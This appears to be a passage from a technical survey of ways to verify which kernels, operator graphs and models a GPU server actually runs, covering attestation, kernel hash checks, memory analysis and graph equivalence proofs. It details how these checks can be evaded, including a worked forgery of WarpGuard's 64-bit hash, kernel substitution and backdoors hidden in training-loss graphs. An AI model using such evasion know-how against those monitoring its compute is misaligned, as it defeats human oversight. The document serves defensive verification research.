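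A request contains an operation, its inputs and a challenge that prevents replay. PAL*M hashes the inputs as it loads them into protected memory, runs the operation, and hashes the outputs. The CPU then signs a report covering the virtual machine's image, the operation, the challenge and the hashes. If the operation used the GPU, the evidence also includes a GPU attestation token. For fine-tuning, the verifier gets hashes of the original model, the dataset, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), the settings and the finished model.

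Large datasets need special treatment because they stay on a disk that the host can modify, and training reads their records in random order. As the program reads each record, PAL*M hashes it together with its position in the dataset, then multiplies the results modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the records can be read in any order. Changing a record or swapping two records does alter the product. The same method would remove the ordering problem from a kernel log, but the product would still change when autotuning picks different kernels.

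The table shows running times with datasets on disk. The increases are relative to the same TDX machine without PAL*M, so they exclude the overhead of confidential computing.

| Operation | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing 1/100 of the BookCorpus dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
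| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| One question to Llama 3.1 8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |
| Chat session of 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues put PAL*M's overhead at under 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total time, and even by that measure the MMLU test and the chat session slightly exceed 11%. For a single question, most of the overhead comes from hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds. In a chat session, PAL*M hashes the model once for all the questions. Preprocessing has a high overhead because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, more than half as long as the processing itself. When a dataset fits in protected memory, PAL*M can hash it in one pass, and the overhead for training GPT-2 falls to 0.014%.

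PAL*M assumes that the host is hostile but that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly. It does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping GPUs, and leaves side channels to other defenses. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to prove that an attacker within these limits cannot forge or replay a report. The proof treats the software in the virtual machine as trusted, so it does not show that the compiler generates the right kernels. These assumptions suit a cloud customer better than a verifier who suspects the machine's owner.

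PAL*M does not measure generated kernels. Its fine-tuning test used Unsloth, a library with many kernels written in Triton, so the GPU probably ran JIT-compiled code that was not measured. PAL*M can attest such kernels only indirectly, by measuring the image that contains the compiler, and only if the server does not load a compiled cache from the untrusted disk.

PAL*M could cover the kernels directly with a small extension, since its design lets developers add new measurements. It would hash any imported kernel cache along with the other inputs, and any newly compiled kernels along with the outputs. Hashing 10 megabytes of kernels would take about 0.02 seconds at the speed PAL*M hashed the Llama model. It would be harder to ensure that the GPU runs the same files that PAL*M hashed.

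## Checking each kernel as it is loaded

Hashing each kernel just before it runs leaves less opportunity for someone to swap the file after the check. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) is an early check of this kind, built for an NVIDIA A100. Its verifier runs in an Intel enclave, a protected part of the host's CPU, and first confirms that the GPU is running the genuine checking program. That program occupies the whole GPU and computes a checksum over its own code, starting from a random challenge. A modified copy should return a wrong checksum or take longer. Adding one idle instruction raised the average time from 0.4941 to 0.4977 seconds, above the detection threshold of 0.4964. The checking program then hashes the user's kernel with SHA-256 and calls it directly.

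SAGE needs no security hardware on the GPU, but it has to repeat the procedure for each new kernel. Recomputing the expected checksum took 22 seconds on one CPU and 102 on another, which is impractical for a model with dozens of kernels.

### WarpGuard's launch record

WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues at NVIDIA, Oxford and Southampton published in July 2026, is faster because it trusts more of the machine. It is meant for robots and other embedded systems, and it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. A component called the prover intercepts every kernel launch and sends the verifier a record with four parts:

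- a counter that identifies the launch
- a hash of the kernel and all the GPU functions it can call
- the launch dimensions, meaning the number of thread blocks and the number of threads in each
- the launch site, meaning the CPU thread and the place in the CPU program that made the call

The verifier has a policy for each launch site, which lists the kernels and dimensions allowed there. If the kernel's hash isn't on any list, someone has altered the kernel or added a new one. If the hash is on the list for another site, someone has substituted one approved kernel for another. If only the dimensions are wrong, someone has changed how the program launches the right kernel.

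A plain list of good hashes would miss the substitution described earlier. Suppose a network has two layers, where the first layer's kernel adds a bias and applies ReLU, and the second layer's kernel only adds a bias. Both kernels are on the allowlist. An intruder who changes one pointer in the CPU program's memory can make the first layer launch the second layer's kernel. Every hash still matches, but the network no longer applies ReLU. A verifier with a policy for each launch site would detect the wrong kernel at the first layer's site.

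The dimensions matter because they determine how much of the data a kernel processes. With one element per thread and 256 threads per block, a vector of 1,024 elements needs four blocks. If an intruder reduces that to three, the correct kernel runs but skips the last 256 elements. The right number of blocks often depends on the input size, so a server with varying inputs would need a rule for each site instead of one fixed value.

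Launch sites are less useful when one piece of code launches many kernels. A runtime that loops over a model's layers may launch every kernel from the same instruction, so the policy for that site would have to allow all of the model's kernels. The verifier could also check the order of the launches, which should be much the same each time for a fixed engine.

The record also leaves out the kernel's arguments, which include the memory addresses of the inputs and weights. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. WarpGuard could detect the swap if the two models use different kernels, but the launch records could be identical if the models differ only in their weights. The verifier would have to measure the weights and also confirm that the program passes the right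 ones to the GPU.

### The prototype and its limits

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded use, with eight TensorRT engines for tasks such as image classification and object detection. Besides recording launches, WarpGuard can trace the path that execution takes through each kernel. Tracing both the CPU and GPU made the engines run 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard traced GPU code by function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it traced smaller blocks. They did not measure the slowdown from recording launches alone, which should be much smaller.

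They also reproduced a known attack in which a buffer overflow diverts a running kernel, and the tracing detected it. They did not test altering a kernel, substituting one or changing its dimensions, but argued from the design that WarpGuard would detect all three. The prototype cannot yet raise an alarm in these cases because nobody has filled in its policies, so it prints the launches it observed and a person has to compare them with what the program should have done.

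WarpGuard's prover runs inside the process it monitors. It uses NVBit, a tool for inserting code into GPU programs, which NVIDIA calls a research prototype and offers with no guarantee of support. An intruder who takes over the process, or an operator who controls the operating system, could presumably send false records. To rely on WarpGuard against a dishonest operator, a verifier would need a launch measurement that covers the operating system, CUDA and the prover, and would still want the prover in a separate process.

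WarpGuard excludes kernels generated at run time. Tracing requires a map of each kernel's permitted paths, and developers cannot prepare one for a kernel that does not exist yet. The launch record needs only a hash, so that part of WarpGuard could probably work with JIT compilation. A developer would list the binaries that the autotuner might choose for each site. If each kernel has one site, this takes no more hashes than the per-kernel list described earlier. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave support for JIT compilation to future work.

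### What WarpGuard's hash leaves out

The prototype's hash is weaker than its security argument requires. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe it as a 64-bit FNV-1a digest of each instruction's offset (its position in the code) and opcode (the operation it performs). But when they discuss altered kernels, they say the hash "covers all instruction bytes". Both statements can be true only if "opcode" means the whole encoded instruction. In NVBit, `getOpcode` returns just a name such as MOV or ADD, according to eunomia-dev's *NVBit Tutorial*.

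If the prover hashes only those names and offsets, it ignores the operands, which are the registers, constants and addresses that an instruction works on. Ivanov and colleagues give this example of an instruction for the A100:

`IMAD.U32 R28, R28, 2048, R28`

The instruction multiplies register 28 by 2,048 and adds the original value. Changing 2,048 to 1,024 would change the result but not the opcode or the offset, so the hash would stay the same. In a ReLU kernel, an intruder might replace the zero in the comparison with a large negative number, which would let negative results through.

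Even two legitimate kernels would share a hash if they differed only in a constant. The verifier then could not detect that one had been swapped for the other, even if each launch site had its own policy.

The digest is also easy to forge. For each byte of input, FNV-1a updates its 64-bit state h as follows, where p is a fixed prime:

h ← (h XOR byte) × p mod 2⁶⁴

Since p is odd, anyone can reverse this step. To give a malicious kernel an approved hash, an intruder can add about a dozen instructions that the GPU never reaches, then try different opcodes for them. They compute about 2³² states forward from the malicious code and another 2³² backward from the approved hash. A forward state will probably match a backward one, and the intruder can join the two halves there. This takes about 8.6 billion short calculations, which a desktop computer could finish in minutes. With an ideal 64-bit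 hash, finding a second input with a given hash would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts.

*The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Noll, Vo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using FNV where such forgeries must be infeasible. A better 64-bit hash would still be too short if the operator supplies the kernels for approval. The operator could look for any two kernels with the same hash, one harmless and one not, and submit the harmless one. Finding such a pair takes only about 2³² attempts with any 64-bit hash.

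A SHA-256 hash of the complete machine code would solve both problems, and would add little time because the prover hashes each kernel once and stores the result. However, some call instructions contain absolute GPU addresses, so the bytes may depend on where the driver puts the kernel. The prover could hash the file before loading it, or replace those addresses with a standard value.

Because the prover stores each kernel's hash, it keeps reporting the old hash if someone changes the kernel in GPU memory after its first launch. NVIDIA GPUs let programs execute code from writable memory, and WarpGuard is not designed to stop attacks that inject code this way.

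### Accepting any kernel that stays in its own memory

A hash list rejects every kernel that nobody has approved, including harmless new ones from an autotuner. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by analyzing each kernel's machine code instead of checking its hash. It lets mutually untrusted programs share a GPU, and accepts any kernel that it can prove will access only permitted memory.

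Honeycomb divides each program's GPU address space into four regions. Kernels can write freely only to the private region, which holds the program's own data. The code and arguments are in a read-only region, so a kernel cannot rewrite itself after passing the check. The check has four steps:

1. The developer submits the kernel's binary along with preconditions, which are limits on its arguments and launch dimensions.
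2. A validator decodes the instructions and works out a formula for each memory address that the kernel uses.
3. The validator uses the preconditions to calculate the range of each address, and confirms that the whole range lies in a permitted region.
4. At every launch, a monitor that the program cannot alter checks the actual arguments against the preconditions. It refuses to launch any kernel that the validator has not accepted.

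Mai and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that fills an array with one value. Each thread writes a four-byte number to this address:

address = base + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

The preconditions limit the block number to 0–127 and the thread number to 0–255. The last write therefore starts at base + 131,068 and ends just before base + 131,072. Another precondition requires the base to be more than 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region, so no write can go past the top. The validator can check this without running the kernel or knowing the exact base address.

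Honeycomb also rejects kernels that read uninitialized registers or jump into the middle of a block of instructions. The analysis is sound, meaning that any access it proves safe is safe in every execution, provided the validator has no bugs.

The compiler does not have to be trustworthy, because the validator examines its output. The author of the preconditions does not have to be trustworthy either, because an incorrect limit makes the validator reject the kernel or the monitor block the launch. Honeycomb therefore does not need a signed kernel or an attested compiler. It requires trust in a validator of about 12,000 lines instead of a compiler toolchain of about two million.

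### How well the analysis worked

Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb for the AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card, and ran it in a server with AMD EPYC processors. They tested 23 applications with 149 kernels, including image recognition with ResNet18, inference with the language model BERT, and fine-tuning of GPT-2 with NanoGPT. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than with AMD's ordinary software. BERT took 2% longer, and NanoGPT was no slower.

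Validation took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel, and 162 milliseconds for all of NanoGPT's kernels. That is fast enough to check newly compiled kernels as they appear. A JIT compiler would also have to generate the preconditions, but many of them come from the tensor shapes, which it already has.

All 149 kernels passed, though some needed changes first. The validator cannot follow accesses such as `a[b[i]]`, where the program reads one address from memory to find another, so developers had to add checks that run inside the kernel. ResNet18 and BERT needed none, NanoGPT needed 44, and 9 of the 19 programs in a scientific computing benchmark needed at least one. One check slowed its program by 19% until Mai and colleagues moved it out of the inner loop.

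Current language-model servers would probably need more of these checks. For example, vLLM's paged attention uses a table to find where it stored earlier tokens, which is the pattern the validator cannot follow.

Compiler optimizations caused other rejections. In one benchmark, the compiler turned the expression −1 − x into a single instruction that flips every bit of x. The validator could not interpret this instruction as arithmetic, so Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source. Honeycomb also rejects self-modifying code and jumps whose targets the program computes at run time, so a kernel it rejects may still be safe.

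The preconditions were tedious but manageable. NanoGPT needed 1,529, and a script generated the ones for matrix multiplication. Making PyTorch use the validated kernels was harder, so Mai and colleagues eventually modified the software that loads kernels onto the GPU instead.

Honeycomb assumes a stronger attacker than WarpGuard does, one who controls the operating system, the GPU driver and the compiler. It still trusts the CPU's security hardware and the GPU's own memory. The prototype did not fully defend against this attacker, because Mai and colleagues had not yet enabled memory encryption for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver.

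A brief search found no direct successor to Honeycomb. Adapting Honeycomb to NVIDIA GPUs would take considerable work because NVIDIA publishes little about its native instructions. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the A100's instruction format from disassembled samples.

The nearest NVIDIA counterpart is another system named WarpGuard, which Santos-Grueiro (2026) developed separately from Lindenmeier and colleagues. It also analyzes machine code when a program loads it, including JIT-compiled code, but checks jumps and function returns instead of memory accesses. Where it can determine the permitted targets, it stops the kernel before an invalid jump. It does not try to detect altered kernels, so it cannot replace a hash list.

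### Safe kernels for the wrong model

A verifier can infer almost nothing from Honeycomb's result about which model is running. A kernel for relu(xW + b) and one that leaves out the ReLU can read and write exactly the same addresses, so both would pass with the same preconditions. Mai and colleagues used BERT for inference and NanoGPT for training, and the validator accepted both, so neither result would help a verifier enforce a ban on training.

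The table compares three checks on the same changes. Its entries apply when the plain list uses a SHA-256 hash of each kernel's full code, someone has filled in WarpGuard's policies, and each kernel has its own launch site.

| Change | Plain hash list | WarpGuard's launch record | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autotuned version of a kernel | Rejects it until someone approves it | Reports it until someone approves it | Accepts it if the analysis succeeds |
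| Different constant in the arithmetic | Rejects it | Misses it if the hash omits operands | Accepts it |
| Approved kernel in the wrong layer | Misses it | Reports it | Accepts it |
| Too few thread blocks | Misses it | Reports it | Accepts it if the preconditions allow it |
| Different weights, same architecture | Misses it | Misses it | Accepts it |
| Argument that points outside the program's memory | Misses it | Misses it | Refuses the launch |

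Honeycomb's monitor already intercepts every launch and reads its arguments, so a developer could combine the checks by having the monitor also compare a SHA-256 hash of the kernel's code, the launch dimensions and the addresses of the weights with a policy. Honeycomb's memory rules would strengthen the hash check, because they would prevent any accepted kernel from altering another kernel's code after the monitor had hashed it.

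The monitor would still need a rule for a kernel that passes the memory analysis but is on no list. On a shared cloud server, it could let the kernel run and log its hash, because the kernel cannot harm other customers. If the verifier has to know which model is running, the monitor would have to block the kernel until someone determined what it computes.

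## Matching the operator graph exactly

A verifier can learn more about which model is running from the operator graph than from the kernels. The graph lists the model's operations before the compiler chooses tile sizes, so timing noise does not affect it. One hash of the graph can also replace a long list of kernel hashes. An exact check compares that hash with the hash of an approved graph.

### A signed graph for every training step

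*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposed an exact check to protect training from malicious code in the open-source libraries that many companies use to train models. Such code could change how a program computes the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, so that the model also learns a hidden second task. For example, a model that rates reviews could learn to rate every review containing a certain name as positive.

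To teach the second task, the program has to run the model forward an extra time for each term added to the loss. Those extra operations appear in the computational graph, which PyTorch uses to compute gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore proposed a trusted computational graph:

1. An expert builds the graph of a clean training step and checks it.
2. The developer signs the graph and publishes it with the model's code.
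3. At every training iteration, the user's program checks that the graph attached to the loss exactly matches the signed one.

Their prototype used Graphviz, a program for drawing graphs, to display and compare the two graphs. They showed how the graph of ResNet18, an image classifier, changes under attack, but gave no figures for false alarms or running time.

A single check at the start can miss the attack, because the attack can work even if the malicious code runs in only some iterations, such as those near the end of training. Counting the loss functions in the graph can also miss it, because the code can compute an extra loss without calling any of them.

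The proposal assumes that the attacker controls only the code that computes the loss and cannot alter the signed graph. Code that updated the model without changing the graph would evade the check. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate at its main task. But a dishonest operator controls the whole machine and could change the optimizer (the code that updates the weights) or the program that compares the graphs.

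*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for settling disputes between companies that ran the same training job and got different results. Its graph includes the optimizer's updates as well as the forward and backward passes. A referee who knows which model the client ordered can reject a graph with the wrong structure without running anything.

### Capture, canonicalize, hash, compare

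The tools for an exact check have improved since 2020. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) describes a function that captures a whole model before it runs. If the function cannot trace part of the program, it stops with an error, whereas torch.compile lets Python run that part. The function returns a flat list of tensor operations, with the shape and number format of every value and the weights as inputs.

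The raw graph is a poor thing to hash, because it contains variable names and the file and line number behind each operation. Moving a source file would change the hash. PyTorch's source code includes a function called `canonicalize`, which is meant to give programs with the same meaning "a single representation on disk". It works as follows:

1. Sort the graph's inputs, with the weights first, in order of name, and the user's inputs later, in their original order.
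2. Sort the operations so that each one comes after those it depends on. If several could come next, go by the operator's name and then by the positions of its inputs.
3. Rename every value `_0`, `_1` and so on.
4. Delete the metadata attached to each operation.
5. Do the same inside any subgraphs.

The verifier then hashes the result, for example with SHA-256, and compares the hash with its reference value.

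An example is a small network with two layers, h = relu(xU + zV) and y = hW, where x and z are inputs and U, V and W are weights. In the second program below, a developer has renamed the inputs `left` and `right` and computes zV before xU.

| First program | Second program | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|
| a = x · U | q = right · V | `_5 = matmul(_3, _0)` |
| b = z · V | p = left · U | `_6 = matmul(_4, _1)` |
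| s = a + b | s = p + q | `_7 = add(_5, _6)` |
| h = relu(s) | h = relu(s) | `_8 = relu(_7)` |
| y = h · W | y = h · W | `_9 = matmul(_8, _2)` |

The three weights become `_0` to `_2` and the two inputs become `_3` and `_4`. Neither product depends on the other, so the sorting rule puts them in the same order for both programs, and the hashes should match. If someone adds a branch that adds h to the result of the last multiplication, so that y = hW + h, the canonical form gains a sixth line, `_10 = add(_9, _8)`, and the hash changes.

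The function can raise a false alarm when an edit leaves the computation unchanged. It does no algebra, so writing h + hW instead of hW + h changes the hash. Renaming a layer also changes the hash, because the canonical form keeps the names of the weights. The sort ignores constants, so if a program multiplies one tensor by 2 and by 3 on separate lines, swapping those lines probably changes the hash too.

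`canonicalize` is internal to PyTorch, judging by its import path in Debian's copy of PyTorch's test suite, so a new release may change it without notice. A verifier should therefore keep its own copy of the function. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) presents an algorithm that hashes every part of a program and gives the same hash to parts that differ only in variable names. A similar hash for each layer would help the verifier find where two graphs differ.

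*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking results from other people's hardware, hashes each operation separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree hashes pairs of hashes repeatedly until only one, the root, remains. Whoever runs the hardware can then prove that one operation belongs to the approved graph without sending the rest. The PyTorch graphs in the paper's tests had 1,000 to 5,000 operations. For a graph of 5,000 operations, such a proof needs about 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

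### Legitimate changes that break the match

An honest operator can change the graph in many ways without changing the model's purpose.

| Change | Effect on the graph | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| New framework version | The recorded operator-set or format version may change, and capture may produce different operators | Approve a hash for each version |
| Operator decomposition | `conv2d` becomes the more general `convolution`, for example | Fix the operator set and the decomposition rules |
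| Fusion | Several operations become one | Hash the graph before fusion |
| Quantization | Number formats change and conversions appear | Approve the quantized graph separately |
| Sharding | Each GPU gets part of a matrix, and communication steps appear | Hash the graph before sharding, or approve each layout |
| Dynamic shapes | A fixed size such as 32 becomes a symbol such as `s24` | Approve one graph with a symbol and a permitted range |

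Decomposition rewrites an operation in terms of simpler ones. PyTorch's default export can contain about 3,000 different operators, its inference form about 2,000, and its core form about 180. The core form should suit a verifier best because it offers fewer ways to write the same computation.

Dynamic shapes are easier to handle than fixed ones, provided the symbols keep their names. By default, a model exported with a batch of 32 inputs rejects a batch of 64, so the verifier would need a graph for each size. With a symbolic batch size, one graph covers them all. However, PyTorch's documentation uses `s0` for one such symbol in its text and `s24` in the output beside it, presumably because a newer version generated the second name. `canonicalize` sorts the constraints on these symbols but does not rename the symbols, so an upgrade could break the match even if the rest of the graph stayed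 the same.

Yao and colleagues treat an approved graph as still valid after fusion, because fusion may change the rounding but not the mathematical operations. Quantization does change the computation, so they require the operator to declare it and commit to a separate graph.

The number of approved graphs should stay manageable. An operator that uses two framework versions, three number formats and four ways of dividing the model among GPUs would need 24 hashes per architecture, or six if the verifier hashes the graph before the model is divided.

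### At which stage to capture

As with XLA's HLO, an early graph is more stable than a late one, but later steps can change what the program computes. In a harmless example from PyTorch's documentation, a custom decomposition rule replaces each two-dimensional convolution with a convolution followed by a multiplication by 2. A hash of the graph taken before that step would still match. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), likewise warns that a compromised compiler or export tool can add operations that appear in the compiled graph but not in the source code.

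A reasonable compromise is to capture the graph after decomposition but before fusion and sharding, and to include the compiler that performs the remaining passes in the launch measurement. A verifier that does not trust the compiler could capture a second graph at the end of compilation. Legitimate passes also change the graph, so the verifier could not compare the two by hash. It would have to recompile the approved graph itself or prove that the two graphs are equivalent.

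### What graph inspection detects

Researchers have published backdoors that sit in a model's graph structure instead of its weights, and some of them survive complete retraining. Childress and colleagues review ways to find them. Static inspection searches the graph, without running the model, for extra layers, unexpected connections from input to output, and custom operations that the intended architecture lacks. It takes little compute and needs no training data, but it often misses logic spread over several parts that each look ordinary, and it cannot find anything that a compiler adds after the inspection.

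Without a reference graph, a scanner can flag a suspicious branch but can't confirm the suspicion. The company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of public models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of various kinds, including possible structural backdoors. According to Childress and colleagues, nobody had publicly shown that the dormant branches Protect AI found could be triggered.

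An exact match is stricter than inspection. It detects any branch added between approval and capture, however well disguised, because even one extra operation changes the hash. But reviewers must still find any branch that is already in the reference graph before they approve it. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added subgraph. If reviewers miss one in the reference graph, every later check will pass.

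The same is true of honest mistakes. The survey also cites a scan of 1,680 public models that found 269 in which a badly designed operation could leak one user's data to others in the same batch. Each of those models would match a reference graph made from it.

### What the graph leaves out

Even a perfect match covers only part of what a server does. The graph omits:

- The values of the weights. It contains their names and sizes. The same applies to other stored tensors, although single numbers written into the code do appear.
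- Code outside the captured regions. This includes the Python that runs at graph breaks and the programs that prepare the inputs.
- Sampling and request handling. The graph does not determine how the server picks the next token, which instructions it adds to a user's prompt, or whether it sends some requests to another model.
- The inside of custom operators. An operator could replace the code behind vLLM's attention operation, for example, and keep its name.

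The verifier has to cover each of these in another way. The launch measurement can include the Python code, the request handler and the custom operators' libraries. Sampling needs additional rules, because a tiny rounding difference can change which token has the highest score. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for proving what a language-model service ran, in which the proof instead recalculates the scores from the model's recorded final state and the approved weights.

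An architecture match does not identify a trained model, mainly because the graph leaves out the weights. A newly initialized network, the finished model and every ordinary fine-tuned version of it can share one graph. So can a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a copy retrained to answer them. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices that alters a model's behavior, changes the graph if the server keeps those matrices separate, but not if the developer merges them into the existing weights.

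Torch-TensorRT's architecture hash ignores the weights deliberately, so that fine-tuned versions can share a cached engine. A verifier can make the same separation and then check both parts. Yao and colleagues compute one Merkle root for the weights, r_w, and another for the graph, r_g, and combine them in a record of each result:

C = SHA-256(r_w, r_g, H(x), H(y), metadata)

Here H(x) and H(y) are hashes of the input and output, and the metadata includes the device type, the kernel versions and the number formats. In the proof system of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), both sides know the architecture from the start, and the cryptographic commitment covers the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a PyTorch loader that checks a model's integrity on an Intel GPU and raises an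 error if the check fails.

The verifier can still work out the model's size from the graph alone. In one of PyTorch's examples, a network with two branches, the listed sizes add up to 10,336 trainable parameters. A verifier could use the same method to check that a model is within its declared size limit, or to estimate how much arithmetic each token takes.

### Who captures the graph

All of this assumes that the graph came from the program that is running. If the operator captures and signs the graph, the verifier learns only that the operator has a copy of the expected graph. An operator could export the approved model on a laptop, send that graph with a genuine signature and a matching hash, and run something else in the data center.

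The simplest remedy is to capture the graph before deployment. The verifier, or someone it trusts, exports the model from its source code, approves the exported file and has the developer put it in the guest image. An exported graph can run without the model's Python code, so a measured program on the server can load that file and reject any other.

If the server has to capture graphs itself, a trusted component has to do it. The component should run in its own process, which the model's Python code cannot access. It should hash the same graph that it passes to the compiler, because a hostile program could otherwise supply one copy for hashing and another for compilation. It should then record the hash in a run-time register or in the data that the CPU signs. The launch measurement should cover both the component and the compiler. These steps do not establish that the resulting kernels compute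 what the graph specifies.

The operator could also run the approved graph once to produce the evidence, then start another program on the same GPU. To prevent this, the image should contain no other software that can launch kernels, or a monitor like Honeycomb's should control every launch.

Cryptographic proofs can replace trusted capture for individual results. In *FlashProve-Next*, the proof uses the approved graph to determine where each block's inputs come from, so an operator cannot connect the blocks differently and still produce a valid proof. Arun and colleagues also avoid trusted hardware, by giving the same job to several companies, at least one of which must be honest. Both methods check only the results that the operator hands over, so neither will reveal an unreported training run on the same GPUs.

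## Proving two operator graphs equivalent

Exact hash matching rejects a graph that computes h + hW when the approved graph computes hW + h, although both give the same answer. A verifier could accept either by equivalence checking, which means showing that two differently structured graphs compute the same function. Several recent tools do this for large language models. Their developers wanted to find bugs that engineers introduce when they divide a model among many accelerators or rewrite it for speed.

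### Rewrite rules and e-graphs

A rewrite rule is a pair of patterns that always give the same result. Two examples are a + b ↔ b + a and ab + ac ↔ a(b + c). With these, a person can turn xU + xV into x(V + U) by factoring out x and then swapping the terms. A program that replaces the old expression at every step must choose which rule to apply next, and a bad choice can lead to a dead end.

An e-graph avoids that choice by keeping every version. It groups expressions that have the same value into equivalence classes, called e-classes. Each operation takes classes as inputs instead of particular expressions, which saves space. For example, an expression with ten additions has 1,024 versions if the operands of each addition can be swapped, but the e-graph represents them all with only 20 addition nodes.

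Equality saturation means applying every matching rule repeatedly. *KestRel* (2024) explains that the process ends when the rules produce nothing new or the program reaches a limit. The table shows how a checker could compare the two expressions above.

| Step | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts both expressions in one e-graph | They share x, U and V, but the outputs are in different classes |
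| 2 | Applies ab + ac ↔ a(b + c) to the first expression | x(U + V) joins the class of xU + xV |
| 3 | Applies a + b ↔ b + a | U + V and V + U are now in one class |
| 4 | Compares x(U + V) with x(V + U) | Both multiply the same two classes, so the output classes merge |

Step 4 needs no rule because the same operation applied to equal inputs gives equal results, a principle called congruence. Congruence lets an equality found early in a model spread through the later layers.

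If the two outputs end up in the same class, the expressions are equal for every x, U and V. If the outputs stay in different classes, the checker has proved nothing, because the expressions may differ or the checker may lack a rule needed to show they are equal. The equality holds only in exact arithmetic, and the two versions may round differently on real hardware.

### How Scalify checks a divided model

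*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which compares a model's graph for one device with its graph for many. The single-device graph is simpler and easier to trust. A verifier could approve that one graph and use it for every way of dividing the model, which would solve the sharding problem.

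Suppose two devices each hold half the columns of x and the matching half of the rows of W. Then:

xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

Each device computes one product, and a communication step called an all-reduce adds the products and gives every device the sum. If x is the row (1, 2) and W is the column (3, 4), the devices compute 3 and 8, and the all-reduce gives 11. Scalify records that each product is a partial result of xW and that their sum after the all-reduce is the full xW. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, Scalify flags the next addition because one of its inputs is still partial.

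An e-graph of a whole language model would be too large. When Zulkifli and colleagues ran Scalify on Llama-3.1-8B without dividing the graph, it ran out of resources. They therefore divide the work:

1. Scalify cuts both graphs at the boundaries between layers and pairs up the layers.
2. Within a pair, it works from the inputs to the outputs in stages, and handles independent parts of a stage in parallel.
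3. It computes a fingerprint of each pair of subgraphs. If a later pair has the same fingerprint, Scalify reuses the earlier result.
4. It passes the relation between the two layers' outputs to the next pair as a starting point.

An equivalence proof has to treat tensor layout separately, because two tensors of the same shape can hold the same numbers in different positions. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) can become a 3 × 2 matrix in two ways. Transposing it gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Reshaping it, which keeps the numbers in order and only moves the row breaks, gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Amazon's Transformers NeuronX library had a layout bug of this kind in the output of its attention layer, and developers took considerable time to find it.

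Programs combine reshapes and transposes in so many ways that nobody could write a rule for each. Scalify instead gives every axis a symbol and tracks the symbols through both graphs. It then searches for a reordering that makes one layout match the other, and checks whether the distributed graph performs that reordering. To keep the search manageable, Scalify limits it to reshapes that merge or split whole axes.

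Finally, Scalify checks whether the two graphs' outputs are in the same e-class. If they are not, it lists the operations whose inputs it verified but which it could not verify themselves, with the source file and line for each.

### Times and bugs

Zulkifli and colleagues generated inference graphs for 32 cores of Amazon's Trainium chips and checked the graphs on an ordinary computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen processor and 16 GB of memory.

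| Model | Layers | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 min 37 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 min 52 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 min 1 s |

The time grows with the number of layers but hardly depends on tensor size or the number of cores, because neither adds many operations to the graph. Mixtral takes longer per layer because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with more operations in each layer.

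Scalify also found, in under a minute each, 17 of 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues recreated from several projects. Most involved a missing or unnecessary all-reduce or the wrong group of devices. The other two bugs arose outside the stage that produces the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software, including wrong reshapes and an inconsistent number format.

### What Scalify's proof depends on

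Zulkifli and colleagues describe Scalify as sound but not complete, meaning that any graph it verifies is correct but it can reject some correct graphs. It may do so when it has no rule for an operation, when a reshape regroups the axes in an unusual way, or when proving the equality requires reasoning across a boundary where Scalify cut the graph. It would also need more rules to handle some ways of dividing a model, such as pipeline parallelism, which gives each device different layers.

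Scalify's soundness depends on people correctly specifying its rules and the starting relation between the two graphs' inputs. It has 25 general rules, and a false one could let it accept a wrong graph. It gets most of the starting relation by adding logging to the compiler, and developers fill in some details by hand, such as which tensors hold device numbers. If the log records that two devices hold the first and second halves of W, but they hold them in the opposite order, Scalify's proof will apply to the recorded order, not the real one. A verifier would therefore have to generate the graphs and the log itself, or have a measured compiler do so.

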